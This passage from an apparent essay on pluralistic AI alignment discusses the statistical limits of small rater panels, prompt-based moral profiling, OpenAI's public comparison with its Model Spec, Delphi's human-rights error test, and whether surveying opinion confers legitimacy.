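Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, with raters from the same five countries as the survey. Having at least ten people judge some of the prompts can reveal disagreement, but ten judgements are too few to measure it precisely. If six out of ten people prefer an answer, the 95 per cent interval for the population runs from about 31 to 83 per cent, so a developer could not tell a population that splits 56 to 44 from one that splits 45 to 55. Combining many similar prompts would give better estimates.

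Developers can also change the prompt instead of the training. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* describes a technique called Dynamic Moral Profiling, which encourages a model to consider a wider range of values before it answers, and reports that this substantially reduced the gap between models and people. The technique takes much less work than collecting new data, but it can only draw on values the model has already learned to describe. Khan's results are also a reason to check that it still works when the wording changes.

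OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public views with the Model Spec, the company's written principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In response, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others.

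All participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States, so they may have agreed with an American company more than other people would. Even with average agreement of 80 per cent, a particular country or group could have disagreed much more often. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared, and left cultural divides, where no single default will satisfy everyone, to later research.

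### What people think and what is right

Even a perfect survey of the world's moral opinions would show only what people think. Jin and colleagues say their human data describe how people respond to dilemmas and do not prescribe how machines should act. If most people in a country would spare an executive rather than a homeless person, it doesn't follow that a self-driving car should do the same.

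The Delphi researchers tested their system against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every failure to affirm a right as an error. Delphi failed on 1.3 per cent of the statements, most often those about poor and homeless people. After the researchers added training examples chosen to correct such prejudices, the figure fell to 0.7 per cent. They were right to treat these answers as mistakes, but they did so because of a principle about equal rights, without first checking whether most crowdworkers agreed with it.

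Rawls's later procedure, reflective equilibrium, also lets principles correct judgements. A developer who follows it can use surveys to find out where a principle has consequences that people reject, and then decide whether to change the principle. Wider sampling helps because people who have never owned a car, or who live with blood feuds, may notice consequences that the developer missed.

The best reply to the objection is about legitimacy, meaning whether the people who make a decision have the right to make it for everyone else. Suppose a chatbot must have a default answer to a question on which reasonable people disagree, and nobody can prove which answer is right. If a few employees of one company choose the default without asking the people who will live with it, those people can fairly complain even if the employees chose the right answer, just as a citizen can object to a good law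 passed without authority.

This reply supports consulting more people, but it doesn't make their answers evidence of what is right. A developer has no good reason to go along with a majority that wants to deny a minority its rights. A survey is also a weak source of legitimacy if the people surveyed have no power over the result. OpenAI chose the prompts, decided which proposals to accept and did not check its final wording with the participants. It acknowledges that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough, partly because people find those steps hard to interpret.
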